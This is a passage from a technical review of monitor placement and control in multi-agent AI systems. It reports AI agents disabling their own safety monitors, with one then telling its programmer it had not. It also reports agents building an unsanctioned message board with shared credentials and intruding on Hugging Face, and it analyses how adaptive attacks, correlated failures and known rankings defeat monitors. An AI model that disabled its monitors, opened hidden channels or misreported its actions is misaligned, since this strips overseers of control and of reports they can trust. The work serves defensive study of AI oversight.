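| 20%, at random | 14.0% (0–29%) | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| 40%, by MESA | 33.1% (18–48%) | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| 40%, at random | 21.6% (7–38%) | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| All | 34.0% (16–54%) | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Even with a detector on every channel, about two thirds of the attacks succeeded, so no placement of the same detector is likely to do much better. Compared with that full coverage, the attack success rate was 1.8 percentage points higher when detectors covered the 20% of channels MESA selected, and 20 points higher when they covered a random 20%. An operator should first move the monitors to the right channels and then spend any remaining money on a better detector, because doubling the number of well-placed monitors lowered the success rate by less than one point.

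The intervals are wide because they are based on only ten systems, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The relative importance of placement and detection may also differ in other systems. Zhang and colleagues cite tests of AI monitors in which the way the monitoring was set up, including where it collected observations, could matter more than the strength of the monitoring model.

The prevention figure is surprisingly high given the coverage figure. If each detector caught only attacks that entered on its own channel, and caught 34% of them, detectors on the top 20% of channels would prevent about 0.43 × 34% = 15% of attacks. The measured figure is twice that. The well-placed detectors may have caught falsehoods that entered elsewhere and passed through later, as a monitor on a cut would, or the detector may work better on those channels. The comparison is rough because the two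 tests used different sets of models.

MESA's placement lowered accuracy on harmless tasks more than random placement did, although the detector wrongly flagged about 14% of messages in both cases. This is probably because MESA's score depends partly on the damage done when filler replaces a channel's messages, and a false alarm also replaces a message with a placeholder. MESA therefore tends to put detectors where their false alarms do the most harm. A gentler response, such as asking the sender to confirm the message, might keep most of the protection with a smaller loss of accuracy.

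### When the attacker knows the ranking

A ranking of which channels matter is useful to attackers as well as defenders. When attackers could corrupt two channels, they succeeded 48% of the time with the two MESA ranked highest and 35% of the time with a random pair. An operator should therefore keep the scores away from the agents.

Li and colleagues then let the defender protect two channels and the attacker corrupt three. One attacker knew the ranking and attacked the top three channels. A better-informed attacker also took the defence into account. When the defender always protected the top two channels, this attacker targeted the next three. When the defender instead drew two channels at random before each run, the informed attacker knew the rule but not the result of the draw. The table gives average attack success over chains, rings and hubs with two models.

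| Channels protected | Attacker knows the ranking | Attacker also knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two drawn from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Two drawn from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two drawn from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |

Drawing both protected channels from the top four lost 3.6 points against the first attacker and gained 10.5 against the second. Always protecting the top channel and drawing only the other one was worse, and the informed attacker succeeded at least 55% of the time. This agrees with the theory that a visible fixed placement is weak when the budget can't cover every route.

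The size of the benefit is less certain. A chain has only four channels, so drawing from the top four is the same as drawing from all of them, and the seven-point difference between those two rules comes entirely from the rings and hubs. The last row is also hard to explain. If every channel is equally likely to be protected, an attacker who knows only the rule gains nothing from it, yet the informed attacker succeeded almost four times as often as the other attacker. Either it knew more than the rule, or the lower-ranked channels were more damaging than the top ones, so the 47.8% is a doubtful estimate of how much secrecy helps.

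The attacks in these tests could also enter anywhere. When Li and colleagues restricted the attacker to one of the channels that outsiders can influence, MESA's placement reduced attack success from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub and from 5% to 3% in the chain. The placement made no difference in the ring, hybrid and mesh, where attacks from outside rarely succeeded.

Drawing from the top four is a rule of thumb, since nobody computed the best odds. A linear program could compute them almost instantly from a table of results for every combination of defense and attack. A hub with eight channels has 28 pairs to protect and 56 sets of three to attack, so the table would have 1,568 entries. Filling in the table would take far more computation than solving the game, because measuring every combination on 20 tasks requires 31,360 runs for each model.

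### A game with simulated payoffs

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) address this problem in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*. One of their test cases is the Agentic Network Security Game, which simulates an attacker and a defender competing over a network of AI agents. Each agent is benign or malicious, and channels connect the agents in a directed graph.

The attacker can either inject instructions into something an agent reads or probe agents to learn which ones it still controls, since it can't see when the defender has reset one. For an injection, it chooses the agent, the value of the malicious goal and the method. One method adds the goal to the agent's normal work, which still gets done, so there is little sign of trouble. The other redirects a tool call, which does more damage but is easier to detect. A malicious agent can infect the agents that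 receive its output.

The defender has four moves:

- auditing an agent, which gives a noisy signal that is clearer for more valuable malicious goals
- reprompting it, a mild correction
- resetting it, which makes it benign again but erases its context, at a cost
- isolating it, which cuts its channels and stops the spread

The attacker gains the value of the malicious goals that the agents carry out, and the defender loses the value of the work the agents corrupt. These amounts are independent, so the game isn't zero-sum. Neither side sees the other's strategy before choosing its own, so Lanier and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium rather than one in which a leader commits first.

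The defender has more to decide in this game than in the earlier placement problems. It chooses both where to look and what to do afterwards, and it can change its choice as signals arrive. A strategy is a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action based on what the player has seen. There are far too many policies to list, so the solution method resembles the double-oracle method, except that it trains each new best response instead of searching for it. Estimating the payoffs for each pair of policies also takes many simulated runs.

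Lanier and colleagues save runs by simulating only some pairs and predicting the rest. They choose the next pair to simulate by a score:

*score = p × q × σ*

Here p and q are the estimated probabilities that the defender and the attacker use the two policies in equilibrium, and σ is the uncertainty of the predicted payoff. A pair that neither side would play gets a low score, even if its payoff is very uncertain. The method adds a little weight to every policy and picks some pairs at random, in case the early estimates are wrong.

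The measure of a solution is its exploitability, the most that either side could gain by switching to another policy. In a test with seven policies on each side, the method already had 36 of the 49 payoffs and reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more. A version that chose policy pairs at random needed to simulate four.

This makes such games easier to solve but gives little guidance on where to put monitors. Lanier and colleagues compare ways of estimating payoffs, but don't test whether the resulting defender protects agents better than a simple auditing rule would. The simulated agents have only a mode and a context age, so a live system might respond quite differently to an injected instruction.

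The true equilibrium of the agent game cannot be computed for comparison. The exploitability score in the seven-policy test covers only the seven policies on each side, and an attacker with an eighth might do much better. Lanier and colleagues offer a certificate, an upper limit on exploitability calculated from the simulated payoffs alone, assuming the best possible payoff for every pair not yet simulated. It also covers only the policies in the pool, and it is very loose. In three test games with known answers and four runs per simulated pair, the upper limit was 52–94% of the payoff range, while true exploitability was 2–6%. Guaranteeing a limit of 5% in one of the easier games would take 32,640 runs, about 18 times as many as simulating every pair four times.

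### Why ranking helps little in redundant systems

MESA's advantage nearly disappeared in programming, where its top channels covered only 1.2 percentage points more successful attacks than random ones, with either a 10% or a 20% budget. Each agent in the customer-service system held different facts. One saw the customer's records and another saw the refund policy, so a lie about the records could mislead the supervisor with nothing to contradict it. The programming agents all received the same problem statement, so the coder could check it if the architect sent a false requirement.

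Extra channels have a similar effect. In customer service, attacks on a single channel succeeded about 35% of the time on average in a chain but only 10% in a mesh, where each agent hears from all the others. On the two random graphs, which had about 20 channels among seven agents and no bridges, the rank correlation between MESA's scores and the actual damage averaged only 0.19 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero for most of the models.

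Redundancy therefore makes any one channel less dangerous and the dangerous ones harder to find. In programming, the hindsight ranking still did much better than MESA, so some channels appeared to matter more than others. Part of that gap may be luck, because a ranking based on outcomes reflects accidental differences as well as real ones.

The operator can test for redundancy before computing a ranking by removing single channels and measuring accuracy on clean tasks. If accuracy hardly changes, the system is probably redundant, and equal or random coverage is likely to do about as well as the ranking. But redundancy only protects decisions that agents reach by comparing evidence, so it doesn't protect a deployment key that the coding agent can use as soon as it receives one instruction to do so.

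### How topology changes the spread of harm

In Li and colleagues' tests, a run ended with one right or wrong answer. In longer conversations, an agent that accepts a falsehood repeats it to others. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, put three compromised agents into each of several systems and measured attack success after three rounds of discussion. Their defence cuts all the channels of the three agents that look most suspicious. They also ran an existing defence, G-Safeguard, which had trained on labelled attacks and identified the compromised agents almost perfectly. These are the results for malicious prompts on common-sense questions:

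| Topology | No defence | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.3% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Tree | 33.0% | 24.0% | 18.7% |
| Star | 50.3% | 22.0% | 19.3% |
| Random | 42.0% | 30.0% | 19.0% |

Without a defence, attack success varied by 17 percentage points across the four topologies. With nearly perfect detection, it was about 19% in all of them. Cutting off the right agents therefore lowered attack success by 31 points in the star, where everything passes through the centre, but by only 14 in the tree. When the attack came through tools, however, the undefended chain was the most vulnerable, with attack success of 48.0%, compared with 43.6% for the star.

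In larger systems too, most of an attack's spread can happen before an alarm that comes two rounds late. In Miao and colleagues' test with 50 agents and poisoned memories, attack success without a defence rose from 5.7% after one round to 20.9% after three. With BlindGuard, it was 3.8% after three rounds.

Removing the original attackers may not be enough once they have persuaded agents that started out honest. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents infected. In its tests, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defence dealt only with attackers than when it dealt with both groups. Infection spreads along the channels between agents, so every infected agent has a neighbour that is an attacker or is also infected. An operator who confirms one infection can therefore check that agent's neighbours next.

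In terms of the placement models, each infected agent is a new entry point. A cut close to the original entry points fails once one missed message infects an agent behind it, while a cut close to the target still works if all the infected agents are outside it. This is a reason to prefer the cut closer to the target when two cuts require equal resources, or to keep a second layer of monitors near the target.

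*Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that agents pass to one another. The first infected coding agent did much of the infecting directly, and the ideas spread less when they had to pass through more agents.

The largest experiment on topology, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Pairs of neighbours repeatedly chose between two words and scored when their choices matched. Live models would have been too expensive, so each agent followed a table of choice probabilities taken from one of four language models. Once 10,000 agents had agreed on one word, the researchers replaced some of them with agents that always used the other, to find the smallest number that would switch the whole population to that word.

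On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share of stubborn agents needed to flip the population was 3% (300 agents) if they occupied the hubs, 16% (1,600) if they were placed at random, and 35% (3,500) if they occupied the least connected positions. Sparse networks took up to 12 times as long to reach initial agreement, but for most of the models, networks were easier to flip than a population in which everyone could talk to everyone.

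This seems to conflict with MESA, which lowers a channel's score if its ends are well connected, but the two studies address different questions. A false message to a well-connected agent has to compete with many others, so that channel matters less. If the well-connected agent is malicious, it can influence many neighbours repeatedly. So an operator worried about tampered messages should look for channels that carry unique information, while one worried about compromised agents should look first at the hubs. Passaro and colleagues didn't test monitors, though, and agreeing on a word is much simpler than resisting a malicious instruction.

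### Larger systems and channels that change

The evidence on placement comes from much smaller systems than the evidence on spread. Li and colleagues' largest system had seven agents, and their main results rest on 20 cases that they wrote and checked by hand. By comparison, Passaro and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. MESA ranks only channels between agents, not tool results or memory, and it works only if each channel lasts from one run to the next. If a planner creates new agents for every job, an earlier ranking may refer to channels that no longer exist. Li and colleagues suggest scoring reusable templates of routes, or updating the scores as the system runs.

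Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, take the second approach. Their graph contains the outputs that agents have produced so far, with an arrow from each output to any later one that relies on it. Before every round, the method chooses which outputs to audit. Each output gets a weight:

*weight = rounds since the agent's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it)*

An output's exposure is the sum of the weights of everything unchecked that leads to it, including its own. The method picks audits one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces total exposure.

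Suppose four outputs with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 form a chain, and every agent was last audited one round ago. Without audits, the exposures are 4, 7, 9 and 10, for a total of 30. Auditing the second output stops the third and fourth from inheriting exposure from the first two, so their exposures fall to 2 and 3 and the total falls to 16. Auditing the first output instead gives a total of 18, and auditing the third gives 21. Auditing the last output doesn't reduce the total because nothing comes after it, but the method always audits the final answer in the last round.

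The calculation assumes a perfect auditor, because it treats an output as trustworthy once it passes an audit. It can also undervalue a first audit when information travels by two parallel paths, because the exposure remains until audits block both. A more severe form of this problem made the one-at-a-time method fail against an attacker who picks the weakest route.

Wang and colleagues tested BRA-Audit on AgentsNet, a set of five coordination problems. Attacks lowered the average score from 0.82 to 0.44, and BRA-Audit restored it to 0.82. PeerGuard, which checks agents in every round, scored 0.84 but used 65,800 tokens (the units of text that language models process). BRA-Audit audits selectively and used 54,500, which is 17% fewer but still twice as many as the same system used without attacks or audits. The methods differ in how they audit as well as where, so we can't attribute the reduction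 to placement alone.

*How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) considers where to put a few strong, expensive models among many weak ones, and proves the familiar 63% guarantee for adding them one at a time. It measures success by the error in a mathematical model of agents reaching agreement, so whether the guarantee holds on real tasks is still untested.

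## When harm passes no single monitored point, or monitors fail together

The placement calculations assume that an attack looks suspicious at some monitored point on its route, that monitors miss attacks independently, that detection probabilities stay the same, and that the operator has a complete graph that doesn't change. Ordinary agent systems can break any of these assumptions, and when one fails, the computed placement usually looks safer than it is.

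### Harm that appears only in combination

The software company requires a person to approve any purchase above $1,000. Suppose four of its agents each order $400 of computing time from the same supplier. Each order is within the limit, but together they cost $1,600, and nobody has approved them. Someone may have split the purchase to avoid the limit, or the agents may not have known about one another's orders. Either way, a monitor on each agent's channel to the payment tool records a routine payment. The four monitors form a cut, since every payment must pass through one of them, but no single payment gives much reason to raise an alarm.

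A more capable monitor on the same channel would hardly help. Let o stand for anything a monitor might observe, such as a payment of a certain size. H(o) is the share of harmful traffic that looks like o, G(o) is the share of ordinary traffic that does, and φ(o) is the chance that the monitor flags it. The monitor's true-positive rate (its detection probability) is the sum of φ(o) × H(o) over all possible observations, and its false-positive rate is the sum of φ(o) × G(o). Subtracting one from the other gives:

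*TPR − FPR = sum of φ(o) × [H(o) − G(o)]*

Since φ(o) lies between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is largest when the monitor always flags whatever is more common in harmful traffic and never flags anything else. It then equals the sum of H(o) − G(o) over the observations where H(o) is larger. This sum is the total variation distance between the two kinds of traffic, so:

*TPR − FPR ≤ TV(H, G)*

The distance is 0 if harmful and ordinary traffic look identical to the monitor, and 1 if they never look alike. For the payments, it might come from figures like these:

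| Size of payment | Ordinary payments | Parts of a split purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Under $300 | 60% | 50% |
| $300–600 | 30% | 35% |
| $600–1,000 | 10% | 15% |

The distance here is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A monitor reaches this limit by flagging every payment of $300 or more, but this catches only 50% of the parts and wrongly flags 40% of ordinary payments. If it may flag only 1% of ordinary payments, the best it can do is flag a random tenth of the largest payments, which catches 1.5% of the parts.

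Four such monitors have at most a 6% chance of flagging any part of a four-part purchase, compared with about a 4% chance of flagging something in four ordinary payments. If the company had tested the monitors on single suspicious payments and found a detection probability of 0.9, the placement software would calculate that 10% of harmful purchases get through, when at least 94% of split purchases would.

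*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves this bound for monitors of AI agents. In its experiments, detection recovered only when a monitor could see the combined result in a form it could read.

Placing monitors on a cut of the graph therefore does not always provide the evidence needed to detect harm. The company needs a monitor that checks the payments together, most naturally at the payment tool, where all four orders arrive. The monitor could add up each day's unapproved payments to each supplier. If unrelated purchases push 2% of ordinary daily totals above $1,000, flagging every total above $1,000 catches every purchase split within one day, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The total variation distance for these daily totals is therefore at least 0.98.

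Such a monitor takes more resources to run, because it has to keep records and hold back the payment that would take the total over the limit. It also needs a time window. A daily total misses a purchase split over a week, but a longer window causes more false alarms, because ordinary business exceeds $1,000 more often in a week than in a day.

Monitors on P→K and C→K, the links to the deployment key, have a similar weakness. They cover every route, but the planner might change one setting and the coding agent another, with harm resulting only from the two changes together. Each monitor sees only one change, so the company can monitor the key itself, where both are visible. If the parts of a harmful action never reach the same agent or tool, the company can copy them to a shared log and check them together there.

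The operator can include this in the optimisation by listing the combinations that matter and requiring at least one monitor or shared log to receive all the pieces of each. The list has to be selective, because a system with 28 channels has 378 pairs and 3,276 sets of three. Choosing monitors one at a time can again fail, because a log that receives only half of a combination may detect nothing.

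People who approve agents' actions can miss combinations too. In their survey of threats to agent systems, Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that show each agent's tool calls separately, so no reviewer sees the whole chain. In one of their examples, the reviewer sees a request to schedule follow-up emails but not the five tools it uses, one of which queries a database of 50,000 customer records. Showing reviewers the whole chain would fix this, but each request would take longer to read.

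### Monitors that miss the same attacks

Two monitors that each catch 80% of attacks miss 4% together if their misses are independent. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, they miss 20% together, and the second monitor adds nothing. For cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula:

*share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]*

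m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The first term is the share that both monitors would miss if they were independent, and the second is the extra share due to correlation. For the two monitors above, the total is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations in 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations to judge whether a statement is true or false. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The table applies these figures to the company's best placement of four monitors, on P→K, C→K, W→C and P→C. The attacker's best route is W→C→K, where the monitors miss 50% and 40% of attacks.

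| Correlation between misses | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Complete overlap | 0.40 |

With complete overlap, the four monitors protect the key no better than the two on P→K and C→K. Even a moderate correlation can change what the company should buy. Instead of adding the third and fourth monitors, it could upgrade the one on C→K to catch 75% of attacks rather than 60%, which would lower the attacker's best chance to 0.25. Upgrading is worse than adding monitors if misses are independent, but better if the correlation is above about 0.2.

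There is only weak evidence that buying monitors from different developers keeps them from failing together. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different ones. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families brought no gain. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and the models' accuracy mattered more than their family. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 monitors from nine model lineages and found that mixing lineages didn't improve detection when the monitors were equally skilled.

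Different brand names are also a poor guide to independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) notes that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, which could help explain these correlations.

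Larger groups of monitors may add less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. With an average correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors, the effective number of independent votes was:

*9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18*

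By this formula, adding more similar models would never provide more than about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People also disagreed about many of the items, but shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

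Kohli's panel decided by majority, but in most placement models a single alarm is enough to stop an attack, so an operator with several monitors needs to know how often they all miss the same attack. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that this rate can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs. If three monitors each miss half of all attacks, and each pair misses a quarter together, all three together may miss anywhere from none to a quarter. In Chen's tests, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pair's correlation predicted that they would all fail 2.3%.

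None of these measurements come from monitors placed along routes in a live agent system, so an operator shouldn't simply copy a correlation from them. The operator would do better to send test attacks past all the monitors on a route and count how many get through. If the monitors together miss none of 100 independent test attacks, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss for each route and type of attack.

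Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check for shared errors that needs no labelled examples. They ask two models whether a statement is true and, separately, whether its opposite is true, when exactly one of them is. If both models accept both statements, they must have made a shared error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. An operator could ask two monitors whether an action is permitted and, separately, whether it is forbidden. The check can't expose an error when both monitors get both questions wrong, because their answers are then consistent.

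A cautious operator without test data can group the monitors by base model and, on each route, count only the best monitor from each group. Finding the attacker's best route then requires a larger graph, because the software must track which groups the route has already passed. With three groups of equally good monitors, each agent appears in eight copies, one for each combination of groups the route may have passed. A graph of this size is manageable for small systems, but the method still assumes that different groups fail independently.

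A monitor can also share its base model with the agent it watches. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models more often failed to report a risky action when the conversation presented it as the model's own earlier turn. Telling a model that it had produced the action did not by itself cause this bias. The operator can therefore reduce the bias by sending each action to the monitor in a new conversation, as user input, though this may mean paying to send the relevant context again.

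### Detection probabilities that change

A detection probability measured on past attacks may not apply to new ones. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which compares detectors of malicious instructions, uses six types of attack and fixes each detector's threshold in advance. The simulated attacker gets no feedback and never changes its approach. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it doesn't show how well they would work against an attacker who adapts.

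Other tests suggest the difference is large. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that many defences that worked against fixed attacks were much weaker once the attacks adapted. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), some of the strongest defences on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adapted attacks. That figure is the highest among several attack methods, on 40 cases selected for their vulnerability, so it doesn't estimate the average success rate.

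When attackers adapt, the best odds of watching each channel change, as well as the expected loss. With one monitor, the company's best plan was to watch P→K in 40% of runs and C→K in 60%, which catches 36% of attacks. If attackers learn to disguise code so that the monitor on C→K catches 30% of it instead of 60%, the same plan catches only 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of attacks through that channel. Watching P→K in 25% of runs and C→K in 75% would raise the guaranteed detection rate to 22.5%.

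The company could use the new odds from the start as a precaution. But if attackers never adapted, it would catch only 22.5% of attacks through P→K instead of 36%. Re-testing the monitors regularly and updating the odds avoids some of this loss, but leaves the company exposed between tests.

A language-model monitor reads the same text that an attacker wrote to mislead an agent, so the text may mislead the monitor too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked the model's output before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

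The filter's task was easier than that of most monitors, though, because the test was about keeping known secrets from leaking. The software company could use a similar filter to keep its deployment key out of emails, but it would still need a language model or a person to judge whether new code is harmful, which the filter can't do. The company can limit the damage from a misled monitor by giving the monitor no tools and letting it return only a verdict, but then a reviewer loses any explanation that would help.

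Agents can also lower a monitor's detection probability by switching it off. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from internal coding work in October 2026. One agent switched off security alerts while fixing a test system. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, and had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

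With monitors on P→K and C→K, the attacker's best chance is 0.4. If the company's coding agent disabled the monitor on C→K, a route would be left open and that chance would rise to 1. Each route needs two monitors to stay covered after the loss of any one. This takes five monitors, on W→P, M→P, W→C, P→K and C→K, and the attacker's best chance after one loss is 0.5.

Making the monitors harder to disable probably takes less effort. If an agent can edit a monitor's settings, the operator should draw that access as a channel in the graph and remove the access if possible. A person then has to approve changes to the monitoring code, which slows engineering. The operator can also send each monitor a known harmful sample from time to time and, if no alarm follows, close the channel it watches.

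### Graphs that change while agents work

The graph may be incomplete from the start, and agents may add to it while they work. The incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is an example of both. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving notes for one another in May 2026 in an internal service meant to supply software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI, also describes the board as shared and unsanctioned.

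The agents created this channel using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them to write to the service, so they didn't have to exploit a vulnerability. A graph of intended uses would have missed the channel, but one drawn from permissions could have included it. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July. By the end of the next day, it had also removed the shared credentials from new work and restricted what agents could request. By 8 July, agents had found another way to pass notes through the same kind of service. A monitor that read only the original notes would have missed the new ones.

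For the software company, monitors on P→K and C→K would still cover a new route through a shared folder, because they are next to the target. But they would fail if the planner created a temporary agent, D, and gave it the key, since the route P→D→K passes neither monitor. The attacker's computed best chance would still be 0.4, although the true chance would be 1.

The company can prevent this by restricting which channels may exist. If every use of the key has to go through one gateway that only approved agents can reach, a single monitor there covers all routes to the key, however many agents the planner creates. Temporary agents would then have to ask the coding agent to publish their work, which could cause delays. The gateway also becomes a single point of failure, and its monitor has to judge every kind of request.

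Restricting channels throughout the system can also cause more of the agents' work to be labelled sensitive, and a security policy might then block it. In Gregory and colleagues' simulations of information-flow control, an agent that forwards sensitive data takes on the data's label and keeps it, so its later work counts as sensitive too. With fewer direct channels, messages pass through more agents and spread the label further. When four of a task's 20 tool calls introduced sensitive data, about five percentage points more calls were labelled sensitive in a five-agent star than in a system with a direct channel for every exchange the task required. In a ring, the increase was about three points.

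A moderate restriction may be enough. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a random network with 30% of the possible channels can perform nearly as well as a full mesh, with about 70% fewer channels to monitor. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents also reduced the spread. But labels continued to spread even with ideal channels, so the operator also needs a safe way to remove them. The simulations never removed a label, so they probably overstate the loss in a system that can.

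The company could prepare templates for channels that it can't forbid, as Li and colleagues suggested for their channel rankings. One template might assign the same type of monitor as C→K to any new agent that receives outside content and can publish code, so the monitor can start when the agent does. But the number of monitors and the chance of a false alarm both grow with the number of agents. The templates may also fit new agents badly, and Li and colleagues didn't test the idea.

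Re-solving the whole placement after each change makes better use of a fixed budget, because the software can move monitors from channels that have become less important. For a system as small as the software company's, the calculation takes almost no time, but new channels have no measured detection probabilities. With MESA's two tests and 20 test tasks, each new channel would need at least 40 runs before it had a score, and a temporary agent might finish its work before then. The company could keep new channels closed until it has updated the placement, but this would remove much of the benefit of creating agents on demand.

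It therefore makes sense to restrict access to the most valuable targets, use templates for short-lived agents, and re-solve when a lasting channel appears. All three depend on noticing new channels, so the operator should also compare observed traffic with the declared graph and raise an alarm when they differ. Someone then has to act on the alarm. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' message board, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents kept using the board until the service failed a week later.

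## What the attacker knows, wants and can coordinate

Interdiction models and security games assume a single capable opponent who knows what the defender has committed to, makes the best possible choice and strikes. An operator of AI agents has at least four kinds of opponent to plan for:

- an outsider who plants instructions in web pages, emails or files that agents will read
- one compromised agent, which serves an attacker but keeps its normal permissions
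- a model that pursues an aim of its own, such as passing a test by cheating
- several agents that act together, because one of them organises the rest or because they copy one another

The table compares them with the attackers in the two families of models.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Aim | Rationality | Attempts | Response to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In interdiction models | Graph, monitor positions and detection probabilities | The best route to a target | Perfect | One | None |
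| In security games | The odds, but not the draw | The target with the highest payoff | Perfect | One | Avoids well-covered targets |
| Outsider | What test messages and traffic reveal | Money, data or access | Often reuses attacks that worked elsewhere | Thousands, at little cost | Weak if new accounts are easy to open |
| Compromised agent | Whatever that agent can read | Set by the attacker | Limited by the agent's abilities | Many, until someone resets it | The attacker loses one agent |
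| Model with its own aim | Possibly the monitoring code | Uncertain, and may depend on the task | Skilled, but sometimes misinformed | Many, across runs and copies | Training may correct it or teach it to hide |
| Several agents | Whatever any member has found and shared | A common plan or a copied habit | Anything from planning to imitation | Many at once | Weak if the group can sacrifice a member |

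The last four rows are approximate, since outsiders range from teenagers to intelligence services. Even so, the gap between models and practice looks widest in the last two columns.

### Knowledge

An attacker may know where the monitors are, know only the probability that each location is monitored, or know nothing about their placement. In a zero-sum model, it is cautious to assume the attacker knows more, because the computed loss is already the loss from the attacker's best choice.

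A cautious assumption about what attackers know can lead a company to buy too few monitors. If it assumes attackers see the result of every random draw, it would buy none, even though one monitor catches 36% of attacks when the draw is hidden.

When the attacker's and defender's payoffs are not opposed, the defender can lose more by assuming the attacker knows too much. The company could check the wiki slightly less often than the other two permissions, so that the attacker who only wants to boast chooses it, for an expected loss of 1.36 units. But an attacker who doesn't know these odds has no reason to prefer the wiki. If the attacker picks a permission at random, the expected loss rises to 3.97. With the zero-sum odds, which ignore the attacker's motives, the expected loss from a random pick would be 3.17.

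Some attackers have only partial information about the defender's strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues cite an experiment by Pita and others in which volunteers chose targets after a limited look at that strategy. The defence that performed best allowed for anchoring, the tendency to start from a default belief and adjust it too little. Language models may have other biases, which an operator would need to measure before relying on them.

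Even when agents encrypt their messages, an observer on the network can see which agents contact each other, when, and how much they send. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, trained a classifier on this information alone. On traffic from real agents, it identified the type of task about six times as often as chance, and it could do so from the opening of an exchange. Dangol also found that three hosting providers stood in front of 75% of 1,424 public agent endpoints, so a few companies are well placed to observe this traffic. The classifier failed on workflows unlike those in its training data, and Dangol didn't test whether traffic also reveals monitors.

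Agents inside the system can know more about it than outsiders but may still be badly wrong. METR found that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer. The scorer did not do this, but the belief shaped days of the agents' work.

### Aims

Every payoff in a security game is an estimate, and the attacker's payoffs are the hardest to estimate. There are three common ways to account for this uncertainty.

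A Bayesian game includes several types of attacker, each with a probability. Suppose 20% of the company's attackers want to do as much damage as possible and 80% want only to boast. The company has one perfect monitor, and misuse of publishing, email and the wiki does 10, 6 and 2 units of damage respectively. The company does best by monitoring publishing with probability 0.54 and email and the wiki with probability 0.23 each, with the wiki's probability very slightly lower so that boasters prefer it.

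| Odds designed for | Loss from damage-seekers | Loss from boasters | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage-seekers only | 3.75 | 2.00 | 2.35 |
| Boasters only | 6.67 | 1.33 | 2.40 |
| The 20–80 mixture | 4.62 | 1.54 | 2.15 |

The gain is small, and it depends on the 20% being about right. If damage-seekers make up more than about 35% of attackers, the best odds are the same as if there were no boasters, so a company doesn't need to know whether the share is 40% or 90%.

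Robust methods replace each payoff with a range and minimize the expected loss under the worst values. Suppose the loss could be anywhere from 8 to 12 units for publishing, 3 to 9 for email and 1 to 3 for the wiki. The original odds, 0.625 for publishing and 0.375 for email, could allow an expected loss of 9 × 0.625 = 5.63 from email. Computing the odds from the top of each range gives 0.57 and 0.43, which limits the expected loss to 5.14. If the original estimates were right, however, these odds would raise the expected loss from 3.75 to 4.29. Wider ranges make this increase larger, so it helps to narrow them before running the calculation.

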